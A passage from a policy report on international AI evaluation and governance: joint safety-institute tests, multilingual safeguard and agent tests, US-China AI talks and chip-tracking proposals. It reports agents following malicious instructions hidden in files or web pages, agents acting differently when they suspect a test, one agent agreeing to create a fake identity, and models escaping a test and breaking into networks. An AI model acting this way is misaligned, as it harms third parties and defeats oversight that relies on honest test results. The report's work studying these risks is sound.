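The first exercise is the best evidence on whether another laboratory can repeat a test. The three leading institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same set of school mathematics problems. Each showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. The teams then exchanged code and logs and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed answers of different lengths (International Network of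 AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After they fixed these differences, the Singaporean score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%.

The institutes deliberately used different methods on a reading test that included questions with no answer in the text. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions for the test, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. All three scores are valid, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, and the others are closer to what it does for someone who makes no special effort. If a law had imposed extra duties on models that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered them.

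### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated them from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore put the prompts to both models with Moonshot, its open-source testing tool. Another language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language checked its verdicts, and the human verdict counted if the two disagreed.

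*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models in several languages. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. These figures come from a single run per language and a small number of reviewers, so the small differences mean little.

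The automated judge was less reliable in some languages than in others, disagreeing with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. These disagreements arose most often when the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information and the judge detected only the warning. In one case, a user with a lock of hair from a named man at a known address asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge rated the answer acceptable, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

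Differences in national law caused another kind of problem. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian standards and found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer tested for copyright infringement, because Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired at the start of 2016. One laboratory therefore can't score every kind of harm for every country. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous anywhere, but an answer about copyright or privacy can be acceptable in one country and unlawful in another.

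The Americans contributed only to the cyber part of this exercise. The British team ran Mistral Large on hacking tasks in English and Korean, and American staff were among those who commented on the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Everyone used the same British software this time, so they avoided most of the reconciling they had done in November.

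### Testing agents

An AI agent is a model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as email or a web browser. The third exercise included 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the testers ran in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so bank transfers moved no real money. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. In a third group, an ordinary request carried a risk that the agent had to notice, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

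*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, models that only had to hold a conversation had scored as high as 99% on some types of harm. The tasks and models were different, however, and the agents' pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of such tasks. The smaller agent therefore behaved dangerously in far fewer than the 77% of tasks it failed.

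Scoring was also harder than for conversations. The better of two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. A regulator who received only the automated score for a Kiswahili test would learn very little from it.

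Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a test. One agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a social security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases like this in English. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, two laboratories could agree on a result that doesn't hold in real use.

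British, Australian and EU testers ran the cyber part of the third joint testing exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three, so the body that enforces the AI Act has some practical testing experience. The testers gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than any setting did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but hardly affected the other's, possibly because that model had other limits on its randomness.

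Chance strongly affected the results. On 45 of the 79 exercises in the easier collection, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A laboratory that tried each exercise once could easily report that the model lacks a skill that a second laboratory, using the same code, finds it has. Five attempts at each exercise reduced the uncertainty considerably, but another five reduced it only slightly more. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* adds that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the exercises they failed. A low score can therefore be a sign of a badly prepared test, which is a serious problem if a government treats the score as proof that a model is harmless.

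American staff took no part in this exercise, but the testers used a version of one collection that CAISI had published.

### Principles and guidance in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its everyday performance, a choice on which the institutes had differed in the reading test. They should also check transcripts for faults, state how uncertain the results are, take account of different languages and cultures, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

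The members did not settle whether every test needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, and how flexible a report template should be. The last question matters most for regulators, because Christoph's proposal for shared evaluation reports depends on agreement about the minimum a report must contain.

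At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, individual members offered answers to three of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). None of these answers is yet a joint position. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as biological weapons data or working jailbreaks. France advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test will inform. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems.

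The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends always scoring different models in the same way, but allows different instructions for each model when evaluators want to measure its best performance. As a rule of thumb, evaluators should adjust those instructions on 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the rest, so that the instructions are not tuned to the questions being scored. They should also keep complete logs and record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code and all the settings. With such records, the three institutes in the pilot could have found the source of their disagreement much faster.

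This advice is sound but narrow. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. These are the areas where regulators of frontier models most need help. A footnote cites the requirement in the EU's Code of Practice that evaluations be valid and reproducible, so developers could use the guidance in their work for the AI Office. But the guidance doesn't oblige the AI Office or any other authority to accept the results. The members plan to work on agents next.

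### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes published a single joint assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose results in a simulated network attack are described above. In a second test, the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) gives it a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

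The institutes called the assessment preliminary and stated several limits besides the disabled safeguards on the American models. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on the browser test, whereas the other models' estimates draw on more kinds of task. The simulated company had about 20 computers, no defenders and a built-in path for the attack, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts therefore suggests that it could attack a small, poorly protected business once someone had given it a way in, but provides little evidence about whether it could attack a well-defended bank.

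The testers apparently used a hosted version of Kimi K3 rather than downloaded weights, because they explain that the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. Open weights matter more for repeating the tests. Once the weights are public, a government with enough chips can download the model, which nobody can do with Mythos 5. It can then rerun the British and American tests and publish a different conclusion without asking Moonshot, Beijing or Washington.

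Chinese officials may not trust CAISI's next assessment, however careful it is, because CAISI (2025) also scored models on how far they agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. China's own filing tests include political content too, so each side has reason to see the other's testing as partly political. Cyber results would be easier to share if both sides reported them separately from political results.

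### Slower routes through standards bodies

Formal standards take longer than joint tests, but they can reach more countries and sometimes have legal force. ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards organisations published in December 2023, requires an organisation to manage its AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, putting controls in place, auditing itself and correcting what goes wrong. An independent certifier can check that it does. China and the United States both take part in the committee responsible for the standard, so it has a wider political base than the testing network.

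A regulator can accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that a company has a working management process. The certificate doesn't show whether a particular model can help build a weapon, and a well-managed company can still misjudge its model. It also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, because the standard lets an organisation manage risks according to its own objectives, while the Act requires protection for other people's health, safety and rights.

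European harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect. Once the European Commission has listed a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025.

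A common European standard would let a regulator in Spain accept the same technical solution as one in Poland, and a Korean company could build its product to that standard from the start. But the work so far mostly concerns high-risk systems. For now, developers of frontier models rely on the Code of Practice, which carries less legal certainty.

The third route is the fastest and requires the least from companies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they find and test for risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic,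 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them, so a regulator can accept them only as a record of what a company claims to do. The answers still make it easier to compare companies and decide what to ask them.

### What shared measurement can replace

Even without mutual recognition, a regulator can save a lot of work by using another country's test. If it has the code, the logs and access to the model, it can rerun a small sample of the tasks and concentrate on areas the first test missed. The pilot suggests that this is realistic for simple question-and-answer tests. For agents, scores still depend too much on chance, settings and unreliable judges for one regulator to accept another's results without checking them.

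Better measurement won't settle how governments should respond to a result. Two governments could agree that a model completes a simulated attack in six attempts out of ten and still disagree about whether hospitals should be able to use it. Mutual recognition also requires confidence in the institution that runs the test. Drug regulators assessed each other's inspectorates before agreeing to mutual recognition. The AI network has no comparable procedure, though its members have begun to see one another's code and mistakes.

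A foreign institute also needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model thoroughly, and the June order showed that the US government can cut off access. The network's exercises have avoided this problem mainly by using open models, but regulators worry most about the strongest closed ones.

Members without their own computing power or access to models have played a smaller part in the exercises. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the full set into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cyber results. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. The same is true of Canada, a rich country, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen these roles, or the published reports may omit some of their work.

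More chips alone would not make Kenya an equal. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests were never more than partially independent if someone else controlled the computing power and model access. This finding partly follows from their definition of independence, and twelve projects is a small sample. But their examples also show that useful testing can require little computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours of processor time to study speech recognition in two African languages, and a grant let it control the work from start to finish.

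A state with a modest budget could therefore take part as an equal in narrow tests of open models. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead at least one part and have clear rights to publish. The leading institutes have a practical reason to agree, because their automated judges were among the least reliable in Kiswahili and they need Kenyan reviewers to find the errors. Kenya has no such leverage over developers of closed frontier models, who can decline to let its institute test those models.

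## Talks on AI risk between the United States and China and at the United Nations

China is outside the international testing network, so it discusses AI risk with the United States through ordinary diplomacy. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments have agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other about AI incidents, but have published almost nothing about how this would work.

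### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two governments agreed to start talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that the governments had released few details. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' written accounts of the summit and found that each government meant something different by "stability". The White House presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for relations between the two powers.

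Some former American officials valued the talks mainly as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event in San Francisco that talking helps the United States learn where Chinese AI is heading, what China's vulnerabilities are and how to exploit them. Chinese officials can also read such remarks, which gives them a reason to say little.

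The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, and that Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had noted beforehand that this would be the first such dialogue under Trump. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024.

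Xi then visited Washington, and each government published a list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), from the White House, describe the AI agreement in almost identical terms. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), from CBS News, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

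### What only one side has said

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added less in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own appeal, but describes an action plan for relations between the two countries as something both sides agreed to.

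Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) writes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

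| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Written (September) | Written (September) |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written (September) | Written (September) |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Written, as a joint decision (September) | Written documents still use "AI" |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | Bessent's expectation (10 November) | Absent from both written accounts |
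| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview (20 November) | A general appeal by Xi for human control of AI |

Bessent's wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should start without a human. If an officer launched a drone attack and the drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first version but comply with the third. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is narrower, but each government can cite it to the other.

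Neither government has said much about the November round of the dialogue. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to say when it would take place or whether senior officials would attend, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether a separate round took place that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

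### What an incident channel needs

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the cables, equipment and languages, and made each government responsible for delivering messages to its leader promptly. It set no threshold for sending a message, because the leaders themselves would decide when to send one. Reports of AI incidents would probably start with officials and companies, who would need clearer instructions about when to use the channel.

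Those officials must first know which incidents to report. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. For AI, the only public indication of a threshold is Bessent's reference to national security. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. A low threshold would produce so many warnings that staff might ignore them, while a high one could exclude an AI agent that has entered a foreign network but not yet caused damage.

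The channel also needs staff at both ends who are on duty at all hours, can understand a technical warning and have the authority to act on it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't identify who would staff it. Washington could choose the Treasury, which negotiated the channel, or CAISI, which tests models.

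A standard format for AI incident warnings would save time. Under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a government reports the time, place and nature of the accident, its assumed cause and the likely spread of radiation. An AI warning could likewise give the model's version, the systems it has reached, whether it is still running and how to recognise its activity. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said only that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident.

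The two sides also have to agree on what happens after a warning. The 1971 agreement required the country whose weapon was involved to do everything it could to make it harmless. An equivalent rule for AI might require the country sending the warning to shut down the model and preserve its logs, and the country receiving it to wait for an explanation before retaliating. Neither government has announced such a rule.

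If an American company's agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July, and broke into a Chinese cloud provider, the provider might have to report the break-in to Chinese authorities within four hours. The developer would have up to 72 hours to report it to New York State, which has no duty to tell the Chinese government. Chinese officials could therefore spend almost three days investigating what looked like an American cyberattack. A bilateral channel would help only if the US government heard from the developer much sooner than state law requires.

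A government might not believe even a quick warning, because the sender could blame a deliberate attack on an escaped model. Logs would make the claim more credible, but they might reveal how the model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings therefore suggests "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Discussing the July incidents would let both sides practise before they have to handle a secret one.

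### Whether to trade chips for safety commitments

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, according to Roytburg.

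The argument for a trade is that each side wants something the other can provide. China could offer independent tests of its strongest models, and the United States could offer chips. The US Commerce Department could make a published safety framework a condition of its licences for H200 exports. Because chips age, the United States could keep supplying new ones only if the tests continued. The two governments have already bargained over chip controls and magnets, and the same officials now handle both trade and AI.

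However, the H200 chips Washington has to offer are a weak incentive. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for them, and Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. A more attractive offer would have to include better chips or chipmaking equipment, which would do more to help Chinese developers build dangerous models. Chinese models have also been catching up under the existing controls. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the benchmark gap between the best Chinese and American models shrank from about 15% early in the year to 3% after DeepSeek's September release. Models with similar average scores can still differ widely in a field such as cyberattacks, but the trend makes chips a weaker incentive.

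A trade would also be hard for Washington to undo, because it can't recover chips it has delivered if a Chinese lab stops testing the following week. And if governments get concessions in return for safety measures, they have a reason to delay measures they would otherwise have taken for their own protection.

Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that Trump had taken a firm line on chips. He also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably reply that controls meant to preserve that lead make it harder to treat AI safety as a shared interest. Asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to the China News Service. Asia Times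 (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators argue that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

Past disputes are a reason to keep at least the incident channel separate from any chip deal. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If the AI channel is part of a chip deal, either side could stop answering when the deal breaks down, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

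The November summit was an encouraging first test of keeping AI safety talks separate from chip controls, since Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after the new chip rule. But Beijing had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, including planned tariff cuts and an unresolved tariff truce. For now, the case for separation is stronger for warnings and technical talks, which benefit both sides without concessions from either. Chips could still be useful as leverage in a later negotiation over commitments that would place a real burden on Chinese labs.

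### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Other countries have no seat in talks between the United States and China, even though an escaped model could reach their networks too. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies with wider participation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its yearly report summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policies. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

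Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they can't take up Bessent's claim about military decisions. Their reports and summaries aren't binding. The panel's main result so far is a group of experts that includes both Americans and Chinese. The General Assembly approved their appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The Trump administration still opposes a larger role for international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China in September but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules while in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance but is also willing to keep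 talking to Washington, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

A country such as Kenya or Malaysia still has good reason to prefer the UN. It can take part without owning a frontier model or getting an American licence, and the panel's scientific assessments don't come from a government that sells chips. But the panel depends on what developers disclose, and it can't demand test logs or order a company to stop a model.

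The Security Council has more authority, but it used its September meeting on AI only to hear proposals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify them, and finally creating a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described the July break-in at his company, when the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's attempts to use them for defence and it used a Chinese open model instead. Safety rules that restricted such models could make defence harder for countries that rely on them.

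### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Roytburg, it has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Members could gain training, as well as models they can run themselves. Many governments need these more urgently than a test for loss of control over AI.

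Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Governments that need American approval to buy chips have reason to agree. Membership has given China partners who share its objections to American export controls. So far, this diplomatic support is clearer than any contribution to safety testing.

Joining the Chinese organisation doesn't free members from dependence on a powerful supplier. China promises to share AI, but its draft export controls would let Beijing restrict the deployment of some models abroad. Huawei also can't yet supply many chips to other countries. A government can reduce the risk of dependence by joining the organisation while taking part in the UN panel and joint tests, as long as neither the United States nor China makes it choose.

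### Agreements that rivals can keep without trust

A simple calculation helps to separate promises that each side has reason to keep from those that need inspection. Let g be what a state gains by secretly breaking an agreement, L what it loses if the agreement collapses, and p the chance that the other side finds out. It has reason to comply as long as

g < p × L

For example, if a government values hiding an incident at 5 units and the warning channel it could lose at 50, it is better off reporting the incident when the chance of discovery is above 10%. If it values secretly exceeding a limit on training at 50 and the agreement it could lose at 100, it is better off complying only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. These numbers are invented, and governments can't measure the real values precisely, but verification matters most when cheating is valuable and easy to hide.

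| Agreement | Gain from cheating | How the other side would notice | Need for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods for containing models | Small | It can try the methods itself | Low |
| Warning of incidents that cross borders | Usually small | The victim may find the intrusion | Low at first |
| Human approval of major military operations | Large if speed decides a battle | Hard to tell from outside | High, but inspection is difficult |
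| No use of AI to make biological weapons | Potentially large | A secret laboratory may stay hidden | High |
| Limits on training or releasing frontier models | Large | Training can take place in private data centres | High |

Technical exchanges are the easiest way to begin. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests work on secure test environments and on the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily. If a Chinese lab learns to contain its agents better, American networks are safer too, even if Beijing never shares a test result. Sharing methods for measuring cyberattack skills is more sensitive, because a good test can also help a developer improve those skills.

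Warnings can work without much trust for a similar reason. A government that hides an escaped model risks having its rival discover the intrusion and treat it as an attack. The United States and China were probably right to start with the alert system, since it doesn't depend on inspections, although Amodei's plan puts it last. But a warning system only helps once something has gone wrong. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin in November that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful model.

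The military understanding falls in between. Neither leader wants software to start a war by accident, so both have reason to keep humans in charge of the largest decisions. That reason is weaker in air defence or drone combat, where waiting for a person could mean losing. An outside observer of a missile launch can't tell whether an officer approved it or merely watched a screen. The pledge may influence how each military writes its rules, but neither side should base its defences on the other keeping it.

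The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not set up inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, went on to build an enormous secret programme. A ban on using AI to develop such weapons would still be worth having as a basis for national laws and for cooperation against terrorists, who threaten both the United States and China. Without inspections, though, it would give little assurance about what a government does in its own laboratories.

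James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doesn't think arms control is a suitable model for AI yet. He told the Brookings audience that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, so standards and guidelines are more realistic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete. In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A slowdown by one side can last only as long as that side accepts the risk of falling behind. A joint limit would reduce the risk, but each government would first need a way to check what the other was training.

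## Proposals to enforce safety rules through chips and data centres

Most proposals for checking what a rival is training start with its chips. Researchers can email an algorithm across a border, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of processors and enough electricity to run them. Regulating AI through this hardware is called compute governance. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the standard version of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

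### Why regulators look at hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count them, and few companies can make them. A government can therefore find out who can train a large model, steer compute towards some users and away from others, and enforce rules by limiting what a developer can run. They also warn that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and they advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone.

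DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to weaken this argument in early 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1 came out, with much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, replies that such efficiency gains follow a known trend, and notes that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

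If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 in three years, for a training run of the same length, but the most advanced models will by then be trained on larger clusters. Checks on very large clusters could therefore give regulators a few years' warning of a dangerous capability, but they couldn't keep it out of smaller data centres permanently.

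### What an inspector could see

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, roughly 40% of its top 16-bit speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. With 100,000 of them, a developer would reach the American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day

10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10²⁴) ≈ 29 days

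The same cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three days. A developer with only 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶, so running a small cluster for a long time is not a practical way to break the rules.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers, if each holds eight chips, and draws well over 100 megawatts. An inspector could see the substation and cooling equipment in a satellite image, then visit to count the servers and compare their serial numbers with sales records. The cabling would show whether the chips could work together on one model, and the electricity meter would show whether they had been busy for a month.

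None of this would show what the chips had computed. They might have trained one very large model or ten smaller ones, or answered customers' questions. But counting the chips would set an upper limit on how much they could have computed. Even at their top 8-bit speed, 5,000 H100s could perform fewer than 8 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, so an inspector could rule out a larger training run at that site over that period without seeing any code.

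### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors can only count the chips they know about. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. BIS has no reliable way to track a chip after its first export. One proposed remedy is to equip chips with a way to verify their approximate location.

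The check starts with a server at a known place, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t / 2

where t is the round trip in milliseconds. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Detours in the cable and the chip's own processing time can only make it look further away than it is. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't send it before the random number arrives.

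Suppose the Indian buyer had declared that its chips were in Mumbai. A chip there should reply to a local server within a few milliseconds. Moscow is about 5,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 50 milliseconds. Each reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server, and combining the limits from servers in several cities can narrow down its location.

According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, response delay is harder to fake than a GPS signal and less precise, but precise enough for export controls. Whether it is precise enough depends on the border. Fuzhou, in China, is about 250 kilometres from Taipei, so a server in Taipei would need a chip's answer within about 2.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Fuzhou. Microwave links also carry signals about 50% faster than fibre, so a smuggler who built one could stretch the 1,000-kilometre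 limit to 1,500.

Stealing the key would be a more serious attack, because a cheap device in Mumbai could then respond in place of a chip in Moscow. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The lack of a response would give investigators a reason to visit the buyer, but it wouldn't show where the chip went.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most careful assessment of these methods. It finds that signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust option and would be affordable, though not cheap. They would help investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But CSET concludes that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that one body keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent operator run the servers.

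A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A signal-delay check would give the same result in both cases.

### The Chip Security Act

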